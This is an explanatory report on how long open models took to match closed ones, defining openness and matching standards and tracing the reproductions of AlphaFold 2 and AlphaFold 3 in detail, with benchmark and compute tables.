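# How long open models took to match AlphaFold, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and why

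## What counts as an open model matching a closed one?

Many of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are closed. The company that built the system keeps the trained model on its own computers, and outsiders use it through a website or a paid connection, or not at all. Often another group later publishes a model that anyone can download and that does about the same job. This happened after AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text-writing model. The time between the closed model and its open match is the replication lag.

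The length of the lag matters to the closed model's developer because it measures the company's lead, and to governments because nobody can take a published model back. Users can also strip the safeguards from a downloaded model more easily than from a closed one (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Two people can report very different lags for the same pair of systems without either being wrong, because they may disagree about what "open" means, how closely the models must match, or which dates to count from and to.

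### What a developer makes by training a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight. A model's parameters include its weights and any other numbers it learns, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers plus a fairly short program that uses them, so openness mostly depends on who may copy the file.

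A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the expensive first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as radiology images or well-written answers to questions. Because fine-tuning takes far less computing, a group that could never afford pre-training can fine-tune someone else's base model if it can get the weights. Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, call the fine-tuned model a derivative model.

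Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling either the number of parameters or the number of training tokens roughly doubles the compute.

Compute measures only what went into a model, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how well it performs. A language model's score might be the share of exam questions it answers correctly, and a protein model's might be how closely its predicted shapes match those measured in laboratories. A well-known weakness of benchmarks is that having test questions in the training data raises a model's score without improving its ability.

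### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Bengio and colleagues list four levels of access that people commonly call closed. Outsiders could not use Google's Flamingo at all. They can use the image generator Midjourney v7 through its own application, and they can send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 from their own software. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5. But none of these customers has a copy of the weights, and the company can change the terms or withdraw the service.

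An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download. Weights alone are not much use, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the network's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The training data and training code usually stay private, so a user can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it.

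The developer of a fully open model releases the weights, training code and training data under a licence that permits reuse. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that scores models for openness, gives OLMo 3 as its example of a complete data release. It gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b full marks for availability, because the licence has no meaningful limits, but zero for disclosure of training data.

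The phrase "open source" doesn't fit these categories well. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025) objects to it partly because source code is a set of instructions that people write, while weights are produced by training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has also written one for AI. It requires developers to publish the weights and the code, but only to describe the data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Digital ministers of the G7 (2026) use two labels, "Open Source AI with Open Data" and "Open Source AI". The second is for cases where sharing some of the data is illegal or technically impossible, so only a model with the first label is sure to be fully open in the sense above.

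The date at which an open model matched a closed one can also depend on the licence. The G7 ministers keep "Open Weights AI" for models under an unrestricted licence, and use "Weights Available AI" where the licence limits commercial use, territory or purpose. Artificial Analysis classifies the Llama 1 licence as ruling out commercial use, and the licences of Llama 2 to Llama 4 as allowing it with attribution. A graduate student could therefore count Llama 1 as an open model as soon as the weights were available, but a start-up could not. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* puts the share of models with no licence at about half, which leaves users guessing what they may do.

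How much licence terms should count depends on the reader's concern. A restrictive licence may rule out a model for a law-abiding business as effectively as closed weights would. For anyone worried about misuse, the date the weights became available matters more than the licence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers often cannot enforce licence terms, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

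Access by request is the other grey area. Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, to researchers who applied and were approved. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could get them this way. Its summary table lists the model as "open-sourced", with a footnote explaining that not everyone can download it. By the definition above, OPT-175B was not open-weight on those terms.

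### Three standards of matching

The most demanding standard is replication. Cottier defines it as training a model from random initial weights, with the same architecture as an existing model, and scoring within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. If the original answers 60% of questions correctly, the copy has to reach 58% or a little more. Fine-tuning someone else's base model doesn't count, however good the result.

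Cottier calls the 2% limit somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly because Meta's researchers had described OPT-175B as "comparable" to GPT-3. OPT-175B was about 2% worse on average across the 14 benchmarks with results for both models, so it only just qualifies. A replication also need not be open, since a company can retrain a rival's design and keep the copy private.

A more basic obstacle with recent systems is that outsiders don't know the architecture they would have to copy. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 zero for disclosure of method, so an outside team can't show that its model shares their design. The replication standard therefore hardly works for systems whose makers published neither the method nor the weights, though it does work where they withheld only the weights.

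The remaining kind of match is the open equivalent, an open model of any design that does as well as the closed one on a stated test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, measures how long such matches take. On most of the benchmarks, it sets thresholds five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time from when the first closed model crosses it to when the first open model does. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag is about 4.3 months at any threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross and R1 the first open one.

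Even with a clear procedure, the answer depends on the choice of test. In the same analysis, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that some developers, deliberately or not, train on material close to the public questions. Few benchmarks have scores for every important model, so the first open model recorded as passing a threshold may only be the first one tested. Equivalence is also specific to the task, since an open model that matches a closed one at school mathematics may still be well behind at writing software.

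Human preference offers a way round fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, a widely used public ranking, a visitor types a request, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Equal ratings mean an even chance, and a lead of 35 points means that A wins about 55% of the time. An open model has matched a closed one, by this standard, when voters show no reliable preference between them.

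Votes reflect qualities that an exam misses, such as tone and clarity. They also favor answers that only look good, because most voters won't check a proof or run the code. If the requests are easy, both models will handle them and a real difference in ability may never show. I expect parity in votes to be a better guide to everyday chat than to specialist work. Votes make little sense as a standard for protein structures, where predictions are judged against laboratory measurements.

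### Every lag needs two dates

The lag between a closed model and its open match depends on which date is chosen for each. The lag can start when the developer announces the closed system, when it publishes a paper, or when the public can first use the system. DeepMind's own documentation dates its language model Gopher to December 2020, but the paper came out in December 2021, so the choice of start date changes any lag for Gopher by a year. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, records a model's version release date and its publication date separately.

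The date an open model matched a closed one could be the date its developers posted a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), released the code, made the weights downloadable, or licensed the model for commercial use. A preprint shows that somebody has done the work, but nobody else can use it yet. Code without weights helps only those who can pay for the training, and the OECD notes that few can do that for an advanced model.

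In an invented example, an open system called Birch matches a closed one called Alder on every standard. Alder's developer announces it on 1 January 2021, opens it to paying users on 1 April and publishes the paper on 1 July. Birch's team posts a preprint on 1 January 2022, releases the code on 1 April and the weights on 1 July, and changes the licence to allow commercial use on 1 September. The table gives the lag in months for each pair of dates.

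| Clock starts at | Birch preprint | Birch code | Birch weights | Commercial licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder announcement | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Alder public access | 9 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Alder paper | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14 |

The lag is 6 months from paper to preprint, which is the relevant measure of how fast a rival team can redo published work. It is 12 months from paper to weights, which is how long a researcher who wanted to run a copy had to wait. A start-up that wanted to build a product had to wait 20 months from the announcement. All three figures are correct, but comparing the 6 months with a 20-month lag for another system, counted from the announcement, would show a 14-month difference that may not exist.

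Anyone who tracks lags over time also has to choose whether to record each lag under the closed model's date (a forward-looking gap) or the open model's (a backward-looking gap). Some lags may not have ended yet. If Birch, built to Alder's design, had scored 3% lower, Alder would still have no replication under Cottier's rule, whatever the date on Birch's licence.

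## How long did it take to match AlphaFold 2?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the shapes of around 100,000 proteins were known, compared with billions of protein sequences. Their program, AlphaFold 2, starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

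### From related proteins to a shape

Before predicting a protein's structure, AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related proteins, many of them from other species, and lines up their sequences with the target's in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Each row of the MSA is one protein, and each column is one position in the chain. Where a relative has gained or lost amino acids, the alignment software deletes letters or inserts gaps to keep the columns aligned.

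The columns carry information about shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain, as *Starting at Go* explains. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 sits against a negatively charged one at position 87. A mutation that reverses the charge at 12 may spoil the fold unless 87 changes too. In an alignment with thousands of rows, columns 12 and 87 will then vary together, and a program can infer that the two positions are close in the folded protein. The signal is weaker for proteins with few known relatives, and AlphaFold 2 does worst on them.

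The network uses two tables. One starts as the MSA, and the other stores the inferred spatial relationship between every pair of residues (amino acids in the chain). A stack of 48 blocks updates each table using the other. The distances between any three residues must be able to form a triangle, so the network updates each pair's entry using the entries that connect both residues to each third residue. A final module places every residue in space, and the whole network then runs again on its own output to refine the result.

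The training data came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of measured structures. In an added step called self-distillation, Jumper and colleagues used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and measured structures. This made the final network considerably more accurate.

### The CASP14 contest

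Protein structure prediction has an unusually good test of who is ahead, called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years, its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public, so nobody can look up the answers or train on them. The organisers send out the sequences, research groups usually have three weeks to return predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, counted 97 groups from 19 countries in the 14th round, held in 2020.

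CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages, so 60, 80, 95 and 100 give a score of about 84. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. Scores much above 90 mean little, because the experiments also have errors.

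By this measure, AlphaFold 2 reached experimental accuracy on about two-thirds of the targets and was outscored on only four of the 96. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method.

The CASP14 results also show how long it took to match the first AlphaFold, a different program that led the previous round in 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that by 2020 automatic prediction servers, some of them open to the public, did about as well as the best groups of 2018. Academic groups therefore took about two years to catch up with DeepMind's earlier system, and DeepMind moved ahead again in the same round.

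DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at the contest's closing conference, which began online on 30 November 2020. The talk outlined the design, but DeepMind released no paper, code or trained model with it.

### RoseTTAFold, built from the outline

The group that had finished second, David Baker's at the University of Washington, set out to see how far the outline would take them. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features that DeepMind had disclosed:

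1. The network reads the MSA itself. Earlier programs worked from statistics that other software had extracted from it.
2. It uses attention, a mechanism that lets any position in the chain draw on any other, in place of convolution, which mostly combines neighbouring entries.
3. Information passes back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequences and one for a map of distances between residues.
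4. A further network then adjusts the atoms' coordinates directly. If the input coordinates are rotated or shifted, its output rotates or shifts in the same way.
5. Training is end to end. The error in the final coordinates adjusts every weight in the network, back to the first layer.

This list leaves out most of what an engineer would need, such as layer sizes, the exact form of the exchange between tracks, and the error function. Baek and colleagues therefore tried many ways to pass information between the parts. Their first success was a two-track network that clearly beat trRosetta, the method behind their own CASP14 entry. They then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which runs alongside the sequence and distance tracks from early on, whereas AlphaFold 2 starts work on coordinates only after the other two tracks have finished. The three-track network, RoseTTAFold,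 was the best they tested. Because its architecture is related to AlphaFold 2's but not the same, it could only be an open equivalent by the definitions used here, not a replication.

Memory was the main practical limit. The team's graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models) could not hold the network and a large protein at once, so the researchers trained the network on crops, each made of two separate stretches of the chain with 260 residues in total. To predict a whole protein, they ran many crops and averaged the results. They then either passed the predicted distances to pyRosetta, an existing modelling program that built the full set of atoms, or had the network produce the backbone directly. The pyRosetta version was more accurate. Baek and colleagues attribute the other version's lower accuracy to incomplete training, again for lack of memory, and to the fact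 that it ignored side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone.

On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold outperformed every group in the contest except DeepMind's. It was tested after the contest, when the measured structures were no longer secret, so this is weaker evidence than a contest result. CAMEO, a continuing blind test that uses structures as laboratories submit them to the PDB, provides better evidence. RoseTTAFold beat all the other participating servers there on 69 medium and hard targets between 15 May and 19 June 2021. Researchers also used its predictions as a starting point to determine structures from four sets of X-ray data that earlier attempts had failed to solve. trRosetta's predictions had not been good enough for this.

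RoseTTAFold still fell short of AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: their hardware limited the size of their network, DeepMind's architecture or error function may have been better, and DeepMind used much more computation for each prediction. DeepMind reported using several GPUs for days on a single protein, whereas RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one gaming-class GPU for a chain of under 400 residues, after an hour and a half of database searching. This comparison doesn't show which of the three reasons explain the gap.

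The team posted its preprint in mid-June 2021, six and a half months after the conference. The journal version appeared on 15 July with the source code, the weights and a public server. DeepMind published its paper the same day.

### What DeepMind released in July 2021

DeepMind released the trained weights with the paper, along with what *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Nowaczynski and colleagues, 2024) calls "inference-only code", which can run the finished model but can't train a new one. DeepMind limited the weights to non-commercial use until early 2022. These terms were much less restrictive than those it later set for AlphaFold 3.

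DeepMind made AlphaFold 2 an open-weight model seven and a half months after the conference, before anybody had equalled it, so biologists who only wanted predictions no longer had to wait. The training code, the alignments and the self-distillation structures were still private, however, so other groups couldn't easily adapt the design to new problems. DeepMind retrained the model on complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together, and the result, AlphaFold-Multimer, became the leading program for predicting their structures. Outsiders could do nothing similar until somebody rebuilt the missing parts.

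### OpenFold

OpenFold, a collaboration led from Columbia University and Harvard, aimed to rebuild all of them. Its network matches AlphaFold 2's so exactly that either program can run the other's weights (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, *OpenFold*, 2024). DeepMind's published code made this much easier than Baek's task had been. The developers followed the code wherever it disagreed with DeepMind's paper, according to an early OpenFold project page.

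No such guide existed for the data. Finding and aligning the relatives of a single protein can take several hours, and AlphaFold 2's training set needed alignments for every protein in the PDB plus a very large collection of other sequences. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes the replacement. The team computed three alignments for each of 140,000 PDB chains, using different databases and search tools, and another 16 million for clusters of related sequences. This took more than four million hours of computation. Most of the raw databases were downloaded in December 2021, and the team first released the alignments in June 2022.

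Ahdritz and colleagues selected about 270,000 large and varied alignments from the 16 million for self-distillation. DeepMind had reported about 356,000 from the same starting database. They suspect an ambiguous description of the first filter in DeepMind's paper caused the difference, which had no visible effect on the result.

Training ran on 44 Nvidia A100 GPUs and took roughly 50,000 GPU hours, or about 47 days if all the chips ran continuously. The network reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU hours, 3% of the run, and about 95% after 2,500. Most of the remaining training refined details, such as rarer local structures and atoms placed impossibly close together. A laboratory that only wants to compare design ideas therefore needs a small fraction of the compute used for the full run.

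Some training runs got stuck for thousands of steps at less than half the normal accuracy, and the developers could not tell whether the fault lay in their code or in AlphaFold 2's procedure. They traced the problem to a cap on how much error a badly predicted protein could contribute. DeepMind's procedure applied the cap to every protein in nine-tenths of the batches. Early in training, most errors exceed the cap, and a capped error gives the network almost no information about how to improve, so the network learned little from most batches. The developers fixed this by capping the error for nine-tenths of the proteins within each batch instead. Of five test runs with the original rule, two learned quickly, two learned late and one never did. All 15 runs with the new rule learned quickly.

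The finished OpenFold model closely matched AlphaFold 2. On 90 protein domains from CASP15, the 2022 contest, OpenFold's average GDT_TS was 73.8 (95% confidence interval 68.6 to 78.8) and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6 (69.7 to 79.2). The intervals are wide because some proteins are much harder than others for both programs, so they overstate the uncertainty about the difference between the two. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on half the targets. On nearly 200 CAMEO proteins, Ahdritz and colleagues report averages of 0.911 for OpenFold and 0.913 for AlphaFold 2 on lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances between nearby atoms agree with the measured ones. The gap is about 1% on the first test and 0.2% on the second, both within the 2% that Cottier allows for a replication.

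### Why OpenFold is a qualified replication

The 270,000 extra proteins had alignments but no measured structures, so the OpenFold team needed a model to predict their structures. To follow DeepMind's procedure fully, the team would have trained one network on measured structures, used it to predict structures for the extra proteins, and then trained a second network from scratch on both the measured and predicted structures. The additional full run was too expensive, so they used AlphaFold 2's published weights to make the predictions instead.

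OpenFold's weights started from random values and its architecture is AlphaFold 2's, so it literally meets Cottier's definition. But it learned partly from the outputs of the model it was meant to reproduce, which is distillation. This matters because DeepMind's recipe draws about three-quarters of its training samples from the self-distillation set. OpenFold's labels may also have been better than DeepMind's, because they came from AlphaFold 2's final weights, which had already gained from self-distillation, while DeepMind's came from a network at an earlier stage.

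Some evidence suggests that OpenFold didn't need AlphaFold 2's help for most of its accuracy. The team trained 15 networks on measured structures alone, stopping each after 10,000 steps instead of the more than 75,000 in a full run. They averaged 0.866 lDDT on a set of CAMEO proteins on which the final model scored 0.907. The gap of 0.041 could come from the shorter training, the missing labels, or both. In a separate experiment with no self-distillation, 10,000 protein chains, under 8% of the measured structures, were enough to bring a network close to the early accuracy of one trained on the full set. Even 1,000 chains gave a score of 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's 0.62 at CASP13, although the two figures come from different test proteins. Much of the accuracy evidently comes from the network's design and the evolutionary information in the alignments. These experiments don't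 show whether a team without access to AlphaFold 2's weights would have gained the last few hundredths of lDDT, or how long that would have taken.

### Uni-Fold, HelixFold and FastFold

OpenFold may not have been the first to retrain AlphaFold 2. DP Technology, a Beijing company, released Uni-Fold-JAX on 8 December 2021. Its developers describe it as the first open-source project to reproduce the training from scratch, in notes preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Uni-Fold*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software. Zhu and colleagues call OpenFold the first trainable public version. Both claims could be right, since OpenFold's training code was public for some time before its trained weights, and the Uni-Fold developers acknowledge borrowing from an early version of OpenFold.

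Uni-Fold depended heavily on DeepMind's release. According to the notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Uni-Fold-jax*, the developers modified DeepMind's code and added the parts needed for training. The notes give no accuracy figure for the December version. On 22 April 2022 the developers reported a score on the CASP14 proteins slightly above AlphaFold 2's, but this was for a rewritten program that customers could use only through the company's web service. The new program stayed closed for just over three months, until the company released its code and weights on 1 August 2022. In *Uni-Fold*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) report that it was at least as accurate as the original and trained about 2.2 times as fast on similar hardware.

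Baidu's version, HelixFold, came out in July 2022. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2022) trained it from scratch and compared it with AlphaFold 2 on 87 CASP14 domains and 371 CAMEO proteins. It scored about 1% lower on lDDT for the CASP14 domains and very slightly higher on one of the CAMEO measures, so it also meets the 2% standard.

By this time much of the effort was going into speed. AlphaFold 2 has only about 93 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, but it needs a great deal of memory while it trains. The triangle step compares each pair of residues with every third residue, so the memory for it grows with the cube of the chain's length. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FastFold*, give the amount for one block as

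(residues)³ × (attention heads) × (bytes per number).

With 384 residues, 4 heads and 2 bytes per value, this is about 450 megabytes per block, or more than 20 gigabytes for all 48 blocks. The A100s these teams used have 40 gigabytes of memory. DeepMind's original procedure also processes only 128 proteins at a time, one per chip, because larger batches hurt accuracy. Adding chips beyond 128 therefore helps only if several can share a single protein, and both FastFold and HelixFold introduced ways to do this.

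| Training run | Chips | Time | Chip hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 128 TPU v3 cores (Google's own AI chips) | 11 days | about 33,800 |
| OpenFold | 44 A100s | about 47 days | about 50,000 |
| HelixFold | 128 A100s | 7.5 days | 23,188 |
| HelixFold, more chips | 256, then 512 A100s | 5.3 days | 40,063 |
| FastFold | 256, then 512 A100s | 2.8 days | 20,738 |

Some rows are less reliable than others. Cheng and colleagues calculated FastFold's 67 hours from the measured speed of individual steps, and they evaluated its speed and memory use but not its accuracy. FastFold is therefore evidence about how much computing training takes, and shouldn't count as another replication. Such projections also tend to be too low. Cheng and colleagues estimated a full OpenFold run at 25,774 GPU hours and Wang and colleagues estimated it at 33,328, while OpenFold's developers reported about 50,000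 for their actual run. None of the figures includes failed runs or the computing used for the alignments.

Later work cut the training time much further without making training much cheaper. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues at Nvidia used up to 2,080 H100 GPUs to finish the first phase of training in 10 hours, compared with DeepMind's seven days. That phase alone took up to 20,800 GPU hours, on faster chips than those HelixFold used for its entire run.

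### The lag under each pair of dates

The table gives the lag in months from the conference on 30 November 2020, when outsiders learned what AlphaFold 2 could do, and from 15 July 2021, when DeepMind published the paper, code and weights. OpenFold's developers had said they would release its weights together with the alignments, so the table uses the alignments' June 2022 release date for both.

| Clock stops at | Date | From the conference | From the paper |
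|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold preprint (close, but less accurate) | June 2021 | 6.5 | −1 |
| RoseTTAFold code and weights | 15 July 2021 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Uni-Fold-JAX, with training code | 8 December 2021 | 12 | 5 |
| Uni-Fold reported slightly above AlphaFold 2, as a service | 22 April 2022 | 17 | 9 |
| OpenFold, with training data | June 2022 | 19 | 11 |

An open model came near AlphaFold 2 just under 7 months after the conference, and a fully open model equalled it after about 19 months. Counting from when DeepMind entered the contest, between May and July 2020, would add four to six months to each figure. Dating OpenFold by its May 2024 journal article would increase its lag to more than 41 months, but the extra time mostly reflects the pace of academic publishing.

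The months before July 2021 are the best evidence of how long a company can keep a lead by disclosing little. In that time, a strong academic group with modest hardware started from a conference talk and reached second place behind AlphaFold 2. Every model that fully equalled AlphaFold 2 came after DeepMind had published its method, and Uni-Fold and OpenFold also relied on its code or weights. Nobody knows how long closing the remaining gap would have taken if DeepMind had published nothing.

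## How long did it take to match AlphaFold 3, whose code was withheld?

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024. They described the method at length but withheld the code and weights, so anyone who wanted a copy had to write the program from the description and train it. Several groups did, and how long they took gives some idea of how much time a company gains by withholding a working program.

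### What AlphaFold 3 added

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, but proteins do much of their work while attached to something else, and most drugs are ligands, small molecules that bind to a protein. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes one network that predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and ligands fit together in a complex.

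The network keeps AlphaFold 2's table of relationships between pairs but relies less on evolutionary information, and only four small blocks process the MSA. The bigger change is that it places atoms by diffusion, because AlphaFold 2's method relied on the known geometry of amino acids, which is no help with an arbitrary drug molecule. During training, the program adds random noise to the measured position of every atom, and the network learns to recover the true positions. It learns local chemistry, such as bond angles, when the noise is slight and the layout of the whole complex when the noise is heavy. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

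Each random starting point, or seed, can give a different structure. Abramson and colleagues normally ran five seeds with five samples each and kept the structure with the network's highest confidence score.

Diffusion models also tend to predict ordered structure for stretches of protein that have none. DeepMind reduced this by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions, where such stretches appear as long, loose loops, to the training data. A team reproducing AlphaFold 3 therefore had to generate a large collection of predicted structures as well as write the code.

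### A paper and a website

At first, outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, for non-commercial work and at most ten predictions a day. The site accepted ligands only from a fixed list, so nobody could try it on a new drug molecule, although one of the paper's main claims was about drug binding. The paper came with pseudocode, a readable outline of each algorithm that a computer cannot run.

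Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code but never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). On 14 May, he and others sent the journal a protest letter arguing that turning the pseudocode into a program of similar performance would take "months of effort", and that outsiders might still be unable to validate the result. More than 1,000 scientists had signed it by the end of the month.

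*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, and gave biosecurity as one possible reason. That reason fits this case poorly, because GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave a commercial reason. He said the company had to weigh access for scientists against Alphabet's wish to "pursue commercial drug discovery" through Isomorphic Labs, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

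DeepMind soon doubled the daily quota and promised to release the model to academics within six months. On 11 November 2024 it released the code for running the model, but not the code for training it. It gave the weights only to academics who applied, at its "sole discretion". Users could not fine-tune the model, distil it or use it commercially. These limits remained two years later. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of how the program behaves on different chips, notes that the weights are available only from Google DeepMind and that the outputs are for non-commercial use. AlphaFold 3 has therefore never been an open-weight model in the sense used here.

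### The reproductions

| Model | Developer | Date | Months after 8 May 2024 | First release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | 4 | Code and weights, academic research only |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US start-up | September 2024 | 4 | Weights and code to run them, non-commercial; free website for any use |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | November 2024 | 6.5 | Weights, training code and data, any use |
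| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 (preprint) | 8 | Weights and code |
| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | 18 | Weights and code, any use |

Chai-1's licence changed within months. The original announcement, which a forum user, boboviz (2024), copied on 10 September 2024, limits the weights to non-commercial use, as does the October preprint, *Chai-1* (2024). Chai Discovery now offers the weights under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. A drug company could therefore use Chai-1 on the website from September, but had to wait longer to run its own copy on confidential data.

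Boltz-1 was the first of these models that a company could download, alter and use in commercial products. A few PhD students and a researcher built it in four months, according to Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*. They needed far more GPUs than a university laboratory normally has, and got them through the US Department of Energy and Genesis Therapeutics, a biotechnology company.

In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its supplementary material. They then reordered some operations and enlarged the part of the network that estimates confidence, so Boltz-1 is an open equivalent rather than a strict replication. They trained it for 68,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, which took about a quarter of the computing used for AlphaFold 3's nearly 150,000 steps on batches of 256. They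 reused OpenFold's collection of predicted structures.

OpenFold's own reproduction took much longer. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia had started by June 2024, and BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* forecast a fully open model by the end of that year. The preview appeared on 28 October 2025. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that different kinds of molecule compete during training, so a model can match AlphaFold 3 on one kind and fall behind on another. The team also chose to rebuild the training data at roughly DeepMind's scale, which meant generating about 100 times as much data as for AlphaFold 2. The collection reportedly holds over 300,000 measured structures and 40 million synthetic ones. By December 2025 the project had used roughly $17 million of donated computing. AlQuraishi put the cost of the dataset alone at around $15 million, so training the network was the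 smaller expense.

On 13 March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released the training data along with an updated model. That made OpenFold3 fully open, 22 months after AlphaFold 3's publication.

### Accuracy by type of molecule

Open models matched AlphaFold 3 almost immediately at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. The usual test, PoseBusters, has 428 proteins with such a molecule, called a ligand, attached. A prediction succeeds if the ligand's atoms lie within about 2 ångströms of their measured positions. Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77% for Chai-1, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. With 428 cases, chance can move either figure by about two points, so the two models are tied.

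Wohlwend and colleagues compared Boltz-1, Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 on 541 recently measured structures. The differences in accuracy on protein–protein and protein–ligand contacts were within the margin of error. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, which the team attributed to its additional training data for RNA and DNA. It also made fewer physically impossible predictions, such as those with overlapping atoms or mirror-image molecules. Its structures passed every check 58% of the time, compared with 43% for Boltz-1 and 27% for Chai-1. The Boltz team later raised Boltz-1's pass rate to 97% by adding a procedure that steers predictions away from impossible shapes, without retraining the network.

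Matching AlphaFold 3 on RNA took longer. When the OpenFold3 preview came out, the OpenFold Consortium's *OpenFold3* project page described it as the only model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules.

The gap was largest and lasted longest in predicting how antibodies, which include many modern medicines, bind to their targets, called antigens. This is hard to predict because antibodies' binding surfaces are flexible and varied, and because an antibody and its target have no long shared evolutionary history that could be seen in an MSA. On the FoldBench test, AlphaFold 3 predicted 47.9% of these complexes acceptably, well ahead of the other models tested, according to *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*.

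Results from two 2026 papers show how this changed. Aureka AI Research published *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* with its open model, OpenDDE. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* introduces SoupFold, an addition to Protenix. Both papers use about 160 recent complexes unlike those in the models' training data. The scores are percentages of predictions with a DockQ above 0.23, the usual threshold for an acceptable match between the predicted and measured contact surfaces.

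| Model | OpenDDE's test | SoupFold's test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 66.4 | – |
| Protenix with SoupFold | – | 56.1 |
| ESMFold2 | 51.0 | 48.7 |
| Protenix | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| AlphaFold 3 | – | 47.7 |
| Boltz-1 | 25.0 | – |
| OpenFold3 | 21.9 | – |
| Chai-1 | 16.7 | – |

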